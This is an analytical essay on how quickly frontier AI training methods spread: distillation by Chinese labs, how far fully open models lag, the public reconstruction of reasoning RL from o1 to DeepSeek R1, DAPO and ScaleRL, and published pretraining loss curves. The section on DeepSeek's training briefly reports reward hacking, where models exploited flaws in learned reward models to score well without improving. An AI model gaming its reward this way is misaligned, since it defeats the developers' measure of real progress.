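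Some of the agencies' details conflict with the models' release dates. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek had released R1 and V3 by January 2025, but GPT-5 came out that August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period they gave. They also wrote that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3 because it came out too late.

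Lambert helped build Olmo 3 and advocates open models, but in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) he wrote that distillation probably explained a large part of how they keep up. A week later, after Anthropic's accusations, he estimated in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, compared with 20 billion in one of Olmo 3's fine-tuning datasets. He thought this could meaningfully improve their post-training, but he would not call it crucial. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter much.

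A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, told senators in April that distillation was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary factor. She said it can speed up or replace some phases of development but cannot be used to steal a whole model (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

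The public evidence favours the view that distillation is one factor among several. If it were the main cause, the labs that used it most should have the best models. Anthropic detected nearly ninety times as many exchanges from MiniMax as from DeepSeek, yet the open models that set records in 2026 came mostly from Moonshot and Z.ai. This is weak evidence, since Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected to its own models.

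### If access to closed models ended

A cap on training would not by itself take closed models off sale, but a pause might come with restrictions on access, or a company might withdraw its models. Developers who had used closed models to help train their open ones would then be able to do less next than their existing models suggest.

Developers would not lose everything at once, because they would keep the answers they had already collected. Anyone can also download distilled datasets such as OpenThoughts 3, which has about 10 billion tokens according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*. That is more than DeepSeek used to train its Qwen students. Strong open-weight models can also serve as teachers. Lambert reports that the strongest model is often not the best teacher anyway, and that builders of fully open models have struggled to update their recipes to use the strongest models.

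Developers would lose a teacher model for tasks that no open model does well. Lambert's example is CritPt, a benchmark of physics problems on which American laboratories are far ahead. A developer entering that field can buy a first batch of good solutions from a closed model and start RL from there. Without the closed model, it would have to pay experts to write solutions or wait for its own model to find a few by chance.

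A commentator who visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories expects only a "temporary setback" if they can no longer distill. He argues in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* that they do so mainly because they lack good data, and China has no equivalent of the American firms that pay professionals to produce it. He expects such an industry to appear if there is demand. Independent developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek would suffer most, because companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance can draw on data from their other businesses. Moonshot and DeepSeek have made some of the best open models, so the setback could visibly increase the measured lag.

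The best reason to expect these developers to cope is that they cannot get large-scale RL from a competitor. RL strengthens whichever of a model's own attempts score well. Another model's attempts are often ones that the model being trained would almost never make, so scoring them gives little information about which of its own tendencies to reinforce. It has to generate its own attempts, which takes most of the computing power in RL. A company with a strong RL-trained model must therefore have a working system for running and grading millions of attempts. Moonshot turned Kimi K3 into Kimi K3.1 Pro largely by adding more RL.

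This argument is convincing about the training system, but less so about its inputs. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers for RL, and that distillers sometimes want a large supply of new tasks instead of answers. Lambert thinks the RL-related use was too small to have much effect. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek could probably keep improving their models at coding and maths, where programs can check the results, but would slow down more in fields that need expert judgement. A small company that trained its model mostly on answers from someone else's model would be in a much worse position.

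But a recipe that works inside Moonshot adds to public knowledge only to the extent that Moonshot publishes it or its staff pass it on.

### How far fully open models trail

Fully open projects such as Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), test the public record more directly, because outsiders have everything they need to repeat the training. The pretraining data alone is about 6 trillion tokens. The main training run for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour.

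Epoch tracks the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones, but nobody seems to publish a similar series for fully open models. The scores of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an improved version from December 2025, allow a rough estimate.

| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 80.6% | 80.8% | 79.8% |
| MATH | 96.2% | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| GPQA | 57.5% | 67.3% | 71.5% |

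The scores for Olmo and Qwen come from Ettinger and colleagues, and the R1 scores come from Epoch's comparison. The two sets seem comparable, because both include the 32B student of R1 and Ettinger and colleagues' scores for it are only 0.3 to 2.3 points lower.

The best fully open model, Olmo 3.1, matched R1 in competition maths almost 11 months after R1's release in January 2025, but was still 14 points behind in graduate-level science. Qwen 3 32B is an open-weight model of the same size as Olmo 3.1, released in April 2025. Olmo 3.1 matched it in maths less than eight months later but was behind in science and coding.

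An older comparison gives a similar result. Cloutier and colleagues found that open-weight models caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, with Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. According to Ai2 (2025), the first fully open model to outperform GPT-3.5 Turbo appeared eight months later, in March 2025, though Ai2 used different tests.

Fully open models thus trail open-weight ones by about 8 to 11 months where they have caught up, and by more on tests that require a lot of knowledge. Open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months, which puts fully open models roughly 14 to 18 months behind the closed frontier. This estimate is crude because it combines measurements from different years and tests. The gap may have widened in 2026, when some of the new fully open models were small. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (September 2026) describes a model with 16 billion parameters that matches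 or beats open-weight models with similar numbers of active parameters, which is much easier than matching Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The public floor is probably higher than these models suggest, because it assumes a team with plenty of chips, and Ai2 did not have the budget to train a model of R1's size. Such a team could run Ai2's code at a much larger scale, copy the architecture of a better open-weight model, and use that model as a teacher. Ai2 showed that part of this works when it applied its public post-training recipe to Llama 3.1-405B and reported results competitive with GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3. But Meta had already pretrained Llama, and Lambert sees a general lack of public post-training recipes of frontier quality.

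The public floor is, at a reasonable guess, about a year behind the closed frontier. The best open-weight models are six or seven months behind, and the fully open ones are 14 to 18 months behind. The public floor could fall further behind even if open-weight models keep pace, because developers are not disclosing more. When Islam and Zaman compared successive releases in the same model families, disclosure fell in 11 cases and rose in 6. DeepSeek's early releases met 6 of the 24 disclosure criteria, and its latest met 3.

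## Reinforcement learning for reasoning: how one secret method became public

The best-documented case of a secret method becoming public is the training of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In September 2024 OpenAI showed that its method worked but did not explain it. Four months later DeepSeek published a method that worked about as well. The dates are known precisely enough to measure how long the secret lasted, though the result depends on which event is counted as the start.

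### From Q* to o1

The first public hint came on 23 November 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board had fired Sam Altman and taken him back. Reuters reported that staff researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery. The story, reprinted by RNZ as *OpenAI's latest breakthrough a threat to humanity, board heard* (2023), linked the letter to a project called Q*. A source said that a new model, given vast computing resources, could solve some maths problems at the level of grade-school pupils, and that this had made researchers very optimistic.

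Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify the model's abilities. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"*, a source told The Verge that the board never received the letter. There is stronger evidence that the project existed, since one of Reuters' sources said that OpenAI had acknowledged it in a message to staff.

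The claim that Q* grew into o1 is an inference from their similar subject and timing. However, the researchers who built o1 knew it as Project Strawberry, according to Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*.

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1 and released an early version, o1-preview, to customers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that GPT-4o solved 9% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, o1-preview solved 45%, and o1 solved 74%. Two charts showed o1's accuracy on the AIME rising steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used, one for RL and the other for thinking about a problem.

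OpenAI said little about the method beyond that a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" taught the model to use its chain of thought productively, and that the training was "highly data-efficient". It did not name the algorithm, reward or dataset. It also showed o1-preview's users, including rivals, only a summary of each chain of thought, and gave competitive advantage as one reason.

### What outsiders tried before January 2025

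Many researchers had expected a more elaborate method than the one that worked. One popular idea was the process reward model, a second model that scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. OpenAI had published a paper on process reward models, and Cloutier and colleagues count it among the early signs that the company was working on reasoning.

DeepSeek tried process rewards and gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains that it is hard to define a "step" in general reasoning and to tell whether a given step is correct. The model also learned to exploit flaws in the scoring model, a problem known as reward hacking. A model trained this way can earn high scores for steps that look like progress but don't help solve the problem.

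DeepSeek also tried tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo had combined with RL. Applied to text, tree search splits a solution into parts, tries several continuations of each part, and uses a "value model" to estimate which branches are worth pursuing. A chess position offers a few dozen legal moves, but a language model has about 100,000 possible tokens at every position, so the tree grows far faster. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each branch, and the search then got stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model was also hard to train, so the system could not keep improving by searching.

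Other groups imitated reasoning traces. The Shanghai researchers, for example, trained Qwen on answers from o1, but OpenAI had hidden the most useful part of o1's traces. Solutions written by people are an imperfect substitute because, as Guo and colleagues point out, they often leave out the steps where the solver checks a result or abandons a bad approach. A model trained on them therefore gets little practice at recovering from its mistakes.

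Taking more attempts did not help much either. When GPT-4o answered each AIME problem 64 times and gave its most common answer, its score rose from 9% to 13%. The attempts were independent, so none could correct an error in another.

Public guesses about how o1 worked included the right one. *o1 a technical primer*, an analysis on the Alignment Forum, raised the possibility that o1 used no explicit search and that RL had trained it to search within its own chain of thought. Most of the components were public too. DeepSeek had described its RL algorithm, GRPO, in early 2024. Ai2 coined the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" that autumn, according to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes using the technique as the last stage of training for a fully open model. Nobody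 outside OpenAI had yet published evidence that these components, applied to a strong base model at large scale, would produce something like o1.

The approaches that DeepSeek dropped may still have merit, as Guo and colleagues note. In September 2025, *DeepSearch* added tree search back into RL training. It branched only once every 256 tokens, which limited the tree to about 64 levels.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

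DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, along with R1-Zero, an experimental model trained by RL alone. R1-Zero is simpler and shows the method more clearly. DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a pretrained model with no further training, and gave it maths, coding, science and logic problems whose answers a program could check.

The reward had two parts with equal weight. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer matched the known one or, for code, whether the program passed tests. The format reward depended on whether the model had put its reasoning and answer between the right markers. DeepSeek used no learned reward model for these problems because it had found that models hack such rewards during large-scale RL. It also left out mathematical proofs because it had no reliable way to check them.

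For each question, the model wrote a group of 16 attempts. GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, then compared each attempt with the rest of its group. The advantage of attempt *i*, which determines how strongly training pushes towards or away from it, is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

For example, a group might contain four attempts at a problem whose answer is 12. All four use the correct format, so the format reward adds the same amount to each and cancels out.

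| Attempt | Final answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 14 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 144 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √0.1875, or 0.433. Training now makes every token of attempt 1 more likely and every token of the other three less likely, so it also reinforces any mistakes in attempt 1 and discourages any good ideas in the others. Over millions of attempts, these unwanted effects tend to average out, because helpful habits, such as checking a result, appear more often in correct attempts than in wrong ones.

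If three of the four attempts had been correct, each correct one would have had an advantage of only +0.58, and the wrong one would have had −1.73. In general, when a fraction *p* of the group is correct, a correct attempt has an advantage of √((1 − *p*)/*p*). A single success in a group of 16 has an advantage of +3.87, so a rare success on a hard problem counts for much more than a routine success on an easy one. If all the attempts are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

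The training program then adjusts the weights to increase

min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) *A*) − *βD*

averaged over all the attempts. Here *ρ* is the probability of an attempt under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. The clip function removes the incentive to push this ratio beyond set limits, which stops a single batch from changing the model too much. *D* measures how far the model has drifted from an earlier copy of itself, and *β* sets the penalty for drifting.

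The usual algorithm at the time, PPO, needed a separate value model, often as large as the model being trained, to predict the final reward from a half-finished answer. Such predictions are difficult when the answer may reverse its reasoning several pages later. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the memory and computing power the value model would need. It was more a convenience than a breakthrough, since carefully tuned PPO did nearly as well in DeepSeek's tests on a smaller model.

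Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, for a total of 512 attempts. Over 10,400 steps, the model made about 5.3 million attempts. The run took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips.

### What DeepSeek gained, and what failed

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of many answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest level of the MATH test set, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. Nobody had shown the model how to reason at length, yet its answers grew steadily longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common.

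Its answers were hard to read, though, and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. Training on checkable problems had also done little for its writing. To make R1, DeepSeek added more stages:

1. It fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of readable examples of reasoning, which it had made by rewriting R1-Zero's own output.
2. It ran RL again, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. It collected about 600,000 correct reasoning samples and 200,000 samples of other work, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned on those.
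4. It ran a last round of RL that combined checkable problems with learned rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

These stages made the model's output easier to read and raised its score on AlpacaEval, the test of general chat, from 25% to 88%. Its AIME score rose slightly to 79.8%, level with o1's 79.2%, but its score on GPQA Diamond, the test of graduate-level science, fell from 75.8% to 71.5%.

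In the last round, DeepSeek used the learned rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps. When it used such rewards for longer, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests.

DeepSeek's first attempts at RL on small models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, also failed. Neither model improved meaningfully on the AIME, and both tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters did improve. But in the same report, a 7-billion-parameter maths model from Alibaba scored 22% on the AIME after RL, compared with 8% for Alibaba's own finished version. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the failures, and the small models that failed may have been pretrained on too little maths.

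The RL for R1-Zero and R1, along with generating the fine-tuning data, took 147,000 chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $294,000. This excludes failed experiments and the roughly 2.8 million chip-hours used to pretrain V3. The method was therefore cheap to use for anyone who already had a strong pretrained model.

### What the R1 report left out

DeepSeek's first report described the formula, the rewards, the training stages and the failed attempts to use process rewards and tree search. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) cites the report as a rare example of a paper that gives reasons for abandoning an approach. But outsiders who followed DeepSeek's report got worse results than DeepSeek had.

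Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University measured the shortfall. In *DAPO* (2025), published on 17 March, they applied plain GRPO to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and reached 30% on the AIME. DeepSeek had reported 47% for the same base model. They concluded that the R1 report probably omitted critical details, and that other groups had run into similar trouble. They then found their own fixes:

- Leaving out attempts that ran into the length limit raised the score from 30% to 36%. Before this, training had punished sound reasoning just for being long.
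- A looser upper clipping limit raised it to 38%. With the usual *ε* of 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% could rise only to 1.2% before clipping removed the incentive, so unusual ideas seldom caught on.
- A penalty that grew gradually as an answer approached the length limit raised it to 41%.
- Giving every token equal weight, instead of every attempt, raised it to 42% and made training more stable.
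- Discarding groups in which every attempt was right or every attempt was wrong, and sampling new ones until the batch was full, raised it to 50%.

The final step brought the largest gain. It follows directly from the formula, since those groups have zero advantage. The finished system beat DeepSeek's score in half as many training steps. The researchers released the code and about 17,000 maths problems, so other teams could start from a working recipe.

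DeepSeek had solved the clipping problem more drastically, by setting *ε* to 10 for R1's first round of RL, fifty times the usual value. This figure appears in a longer version of its report, published in *Nature* in September 2025. According to the report, a lower value can make the model worse and a higher one can make training unstable. An outsider with only the formula would have had to find this out by experiment.

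The lag depends on both ends of the measurement. OpenAI released the full o1 on 5 December 2024, almost three months after announcing it.

| Start of the lag | Months to *DeepSeek-R1* | Months to *DAPO* |
|---|---|---|
| Press reports of Q*, 23 November 2023 | 13.9 | 15.8 |
| Announcement of o1 and release of o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Release of the full o1, 5 December 2024 | 1.5 | 3.4 |

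The figures in the top row measure the lag from discovery only if Q* was an early form of o1's method. Even then, they are minimums, because OpenAI's researchers must have made the discovery before journalists heard about it. The figures in the bottom row are the least informative about copying, since DeepSeek had clearly been working on R1 before December, but they show how little time OpenAI had to sell the finished product before a public method matched it.

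All three rows also measure how long it took for someone to publish a method that matched o1, and that method may differ from OpenAI's. By then, OpenAI had also moved beyond o1. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company used more than ten times as much computing power for RL on o3, o1's successor, as on o1.

### Learning to scale it

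After DAPO, the main gap in public knowledge was about scale. A team could copy a recipe without knowing whether ten times more training would help or whether the model would stop improving halfway. Khatri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on this, more than twice as many as DeepSeek used for all of R1's RL. They fitted each training run to an S-shaped curve:

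*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*)

*C* is the computing power spent on RL, *R* is the share of unseen problems the model solves, and *R*₀ is that share before RL. *A* is now the ceiling that *R* approaches, *C*mid is the computing power at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* measures how steeply the curve rises. For ScaleRL, the paper's best recipe, *B* was about 2, so a run makes 80% of its possible gain at twice *C*mid and 94% at four times.

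Such a curve can be used to predict the results of a longer run. The researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, extended the curve to 100,000, and then continued the run, which followed the prediction closely. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 chip-hours predicted the results up to 45,000. They also found that some methods that looked better in small runs did worse in large ones, so a laboratory that can run only small experiments may choose the wrong method.

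Many of the details that researchers had argued about mainly affected how fast a model approached its ceiling, but a few, including numerical precision, seemed to change the ceiling itself. The software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts the ratio *ρ*. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, though it mattered much less once the rest of ScaleRL was in place. By contrast, dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO's formula for the advantage does, made almost no difference. DeepSeek has since dropped that step, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) defines the advantage as the reward minus the group's mean.

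The public still cannot forecast the results of reinforcement learning very far ahead. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026) finds that most teams never use enough computing power for the S-curve to flatten, and that a straight line against the logarithm of computing power fits their runs about as well. Both curves are highly reliable for maths up to twice the computing power used to fit them, but they vary more for coding and planning.

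Olmo 3 is the most complete public example of a reasoning recipe. Ettinger and colleagues released the data for all three post-training stages: fine-tuning on long reasoning traces, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and RL with an improved version of GRPO. RL for the later Olmo 3.1 took four weeks on 200 chips, or about 134,000 chip-hours. That is close to R1's total, though the chips were different. Fully open developers were therefore using about as much compute for RL in December 2025 as DeepSeek had used at the beginning of the year.

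DeepSeek had increased its own spending by then. It put V3.2's post-training budget at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining, compared with about 5% for R1. Its report also describes several fixes for unstable training, including one for "mixture of experts" models such as V3.2, which activate only some of their parts for each token. The software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them can choose different parts for the same text, so training adjusts the wrong ones. DeepSeek made the training software reuse the parts chosen during generation and found this "crucial" for stability. It had been doing so since a model it released in March 2025, so even a fairly open company kept a useful method to itself for more than eight months.

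### The public recipe in late 2026

A competent team with enough chips can now train a model to reason about maths and code at roughly R1's level by following published instructions. The team can choose among several tested versions of the algorithm, download data for every stage, and predict the outcome of doubling a run. The remaining gap appears to have more to do with the tasks the model is trained on than with the algorithm.

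**Environments.** To train an agent, a developer needs many environments, each with a working software setting, a task and a grader. DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 of them for V3.2, with 85,000 prompts. By contrast, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), a detailed public recipe from March, has a main training set of 1,000 travel-planning tasks, and its largest model has 7 billion parameters. Other developers can learn from DeepSeek's report that generating environments on a large scale pays off, but they still have to build the environments and find the faulty graders.

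**Work that programs cannot check.** Public methods have made some progress here. R1's training left out proofs, but within a year DeepSeek had published a way to reward them. It used this method on a version of V3.2 that reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. For general tasks, V3.2 was trained with a model that graded answers against a separate list of criteria for each prompt. Such graders are still learned models, and R1's training showed that results can go badly wrong when a model is trained against one for too long. Khatri and colleagues' curves cover only maths and code, and no comparable public curve seems to exist for legal advice or research judgement.

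**Long agent tasks.** The most advanced public reports describe their results more fully than they explain how to reproduce them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using GRPO to train a separate expert for each field, then merging the experts into one student model that learns from all of them as it writes its own attempts. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026), agents kept improving as DeepSeek spent more on RL, and they improved further on extremely long tasks when they could use up to a million tokens of context. DeepSeek could also merge the models from several RL runs and start the next run from the merged model. An outsider can learn from these reports that the approach works and roughly how DeepSeek organises it, but would have to recreate the tasks and most of the engineering.

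Moonshot and Z.ai probably know more about training agents than the public does. This is an inference from their models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which Cloutier and colleagues judge capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's fortune.

Lambert's textbook describes the science of large-scale post-training as still at a very early stage in 2026. DeepSeek attributed open models' weakness on hard tasks partly to insufficient computing power for post-training, a shortage that no publication can fix.

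### Would another secret come out as quickly?

Several laboratories followed o1 within months, so DeepSeek's success was not a fluke. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview was already solving half of the AIME problems in November 2024, and Moonshot published a report on its RL-trained model, Kimi k1.5, in the same month as R1. Epoch AI points to an example outside language models, in which a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Cloutier and colleagues see a repeating cycle in which a closed laboratory jumps ahead and the others identify the advance, reverse-engineer it and catch up.

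But this secret was unusually easy to rediscover. The reward came from a program that checked answers, the algorithm had already been published, and the final RL runs cost less than many houses. A method that depended on thousands of well-made environments, or on dozens of small engineering fixes that worked only together, would take longer to rebuild even if everyone knew about it.

OpenAI had also revealed that a working method existed. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one runner had done it, others stopped doubting that they could. Suppose a working method is worth $3 million to a laboratory and a serious attempt costs $300,000. If its researchers think they have a 5% chance of success, the attempt is worth $150,000 on average, and a sensible manager turns it down. If a rival then publishes its scores without revealing any of its method, the researchers may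 raise their estimate to 50%, which makes the same attempt worth $1.5 million on average.

Knowing that success is possible also keeps people going after a failure. DeepSeek's first small models did not improve, and a team without o1 as an example might well have stopped there. DAPO had an even clearer target, because DeepSeek had published a score of 47% for the same model on which DAPO got 30%. Without DeepSeek's score, 30% could easily have looked like the limit of the method.

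The dates fit this explanation. Almost ten months passed between the reports about Q* and the announcement of o1, and nobody published a comparable method in that time, although the press covered the rumour widely. DeepSeek published one just over four months after OpenAI published its scores and curves.

Better base models could also explain the timing, since DeepSeek released V3 only in December 2024. But DeepSeek reports that RL also brought substantial gains on its 230-billion-parameter model, whose base had existed since May. DeepSeek may also have been on the right track before o1. It had already published GRPO, and one sentence in its report could mean that it ran its RL experiments on Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter maths model before o1 came out, though the sentence may refer only to the date of Alibaba's model. If DeepSeek did run them that early, o1's announcement probably sped up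 R1 but wasn't necessary for it.

The examples of quick copying are also a biased sample, because people can study only the secrets that became public. Not every method is visible in a product, either. Customers could see that o1 reasoned better than GPT-4o, but no one could tell from V3.2's answers how DeepSeek had kept its training stable, and a method that halves the cost of pretraining might show up only as a higher profit margin.

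Four to six months is therefore a fair estimate of the lag for a simple method whose results a laboratory has advertised. For a method that outsiders do not know exists, the fourteen months from Q* to R1 are a better starting point, but probably too short, because newspapers had reported that Q* existed.

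## Unreleased models and withheld research at the end of 2026

OpenAI's secret about reasoning showed up in a product that anyone could buy. Unreleased models and unpublished research leave fewer traces, but more evidence than usual about both came out in late 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic published internal measurements of their pretraining, and METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reported on eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic.

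### The decline of publication

The leading laboratories used to explain their models in some detail. Google researchers published the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in 2017. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the number of parameters and training tokens and the share of each source in the training data. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 cited competition and safety as reasons for leaving out the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data and training method.

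Google DeepMind kept publishing for longer. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former researchers, reported that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. DeepMind still put out hundreds of papers a year, but that count is a poor measure of how much it withheld, since a company can publish freely on biology and weather while holding back a paper that would improve a rival's pretraining.

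DeepMind's six-month embargo on strategic papers is about as long as open-weight models take to catch up in ability, but it applies only to papers that the company has agreed to release. If managers reject a paper, or researchers don't write one because they expect a refusal, the result stays secret until somebody else finds it or an employee leaves. Six months is therefore the minimum delay for DeepMind's strategic work, and outsiders cannot calculate the average.

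### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI broke with this habit on 22 November 2026, when it published measurements but no methods. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that the pace at which developers train better predictors of text is the key to understanding progress in AI. He proposed pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, as a measure that companies could share. OpenAI had tested 13 of its base models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training, and it included the internal model beyond GPT-6.2.

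overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The last two columns below convert them into perplexity and into the probability that the model typically gave to the correct token (a geometric average).

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
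| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

These small differences in how well a model guesses each token add up over the thousands it writes in a single piece of work.

Two days later METR fitted two connected straight lines to the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) estimates that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. The fit leaves out the internal model. At the earlier rate, OpenAI would have needed more than five years to match nine months of progress at the later rate. If the later rate continued, a model with a loss of 0.76 would have a successor in Pachocki's range within five or six months.

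The figure of seven is uncertain. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was 0.08, about as much as METR's first line falls over its whole length. That line therefore averages one early drop and a long, nearly flat stretch, and its slope depends on how much weight the early drop gets. METR has since widened its estimate to between four and ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish news site.

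Competitors can see from the curve how quickly OpenAI is improving and that pretraining still yields gains. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomed the chart as rare confirmation from a closed laboratory of what he had argued for a year. Such confirmation can encourage rivals, as o1's scores did in 2024.

But the curve doesn't show the model's architecture, data or settings. Raschka would have liked to see loss plotted against training compute, because a laboratory can reach the same loss with ten times the compute or with a method ten times as efficient. The curve also doesn't show what the internal model can do. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

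### Why the curve may have bent

If the fall in 2026 came from new methods that OpenAI found that year, the company is quickly adding to what outsiders don't know. If it came mostly from using more chips, a well-equipped team could do much the same with public methods.

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, gives a more ordinary explanation than either. OpenAI was widely known to have struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's plot, its president Greg Brockman described a model codenamed Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of routine research, and then trained a few larger models in quick succession because it had accumulated spare computing power. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2,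 which is enough time for a major training run, since outsiders usually estimate that one takes three to four months.

gw doesn't claim that this is definitely true, only that METR should have treated it as the default explanation. That seems right. It accounts for both the flat stretch and the timing of the bend, whereas an explanation based on AI-assisted research accounts only for the bend. Pachocki himself placed a possible "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining in 2027 at the earliest, so he presumably doesn't think that one caused the fall in 2026.

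If gw is right, outsiders should worry less about how fast OpenAI is making new discoveries, but they would know no more about its earlier ones. Two years of ordinary research that OpenAI never published is as secret as a breakthrough made last month, and it may be harder to rediscover, as any method made up of many small fixes may be.

Part of the bend could also come from how loss is measured. Loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If a model's total loss on a file is 910 and its tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens, the loss per token is 0.91. An equally good model whose tokenizer splits the same file into 1,200 tokens gets 0.76. In principle, a change of tokenizer could account for the whole difference in loss per token between GPT-4 and the model that began to do groundbreaking mathematics.

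The known change, OpenAI's switch to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary for GPT-4o, would have the opposite effect. Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart may not correct for it. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer, longer tokens, which raises the loss per token. Without a correction, the models from GPT-4o onwards would look worse relative to GPT-4 than they are. The corrected curve would then be less flat from 2023 to 2025 and bend less sharply, but it would still fall during 2026.

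The choice of text is harder to dismiss, because the whole sample is code. Raschka describes choosing how much code to include as one of the dull but useful decisions in pretraining. A laboratory that raised the share of code would lower its model's loss on this sample without improving its predictions of other text. OpenAI's models have improved at much besides code in 2026, so this is unlikely to be the main cause, but it may have exaggerated the slope.

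### Anthropic's curve, and the missing break in the benchmarks

Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures, and Anthropic did so four days after his post. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, thanked Pachocki for sharing data that laboratories rarely share and replied with Anthropic's loss curve.

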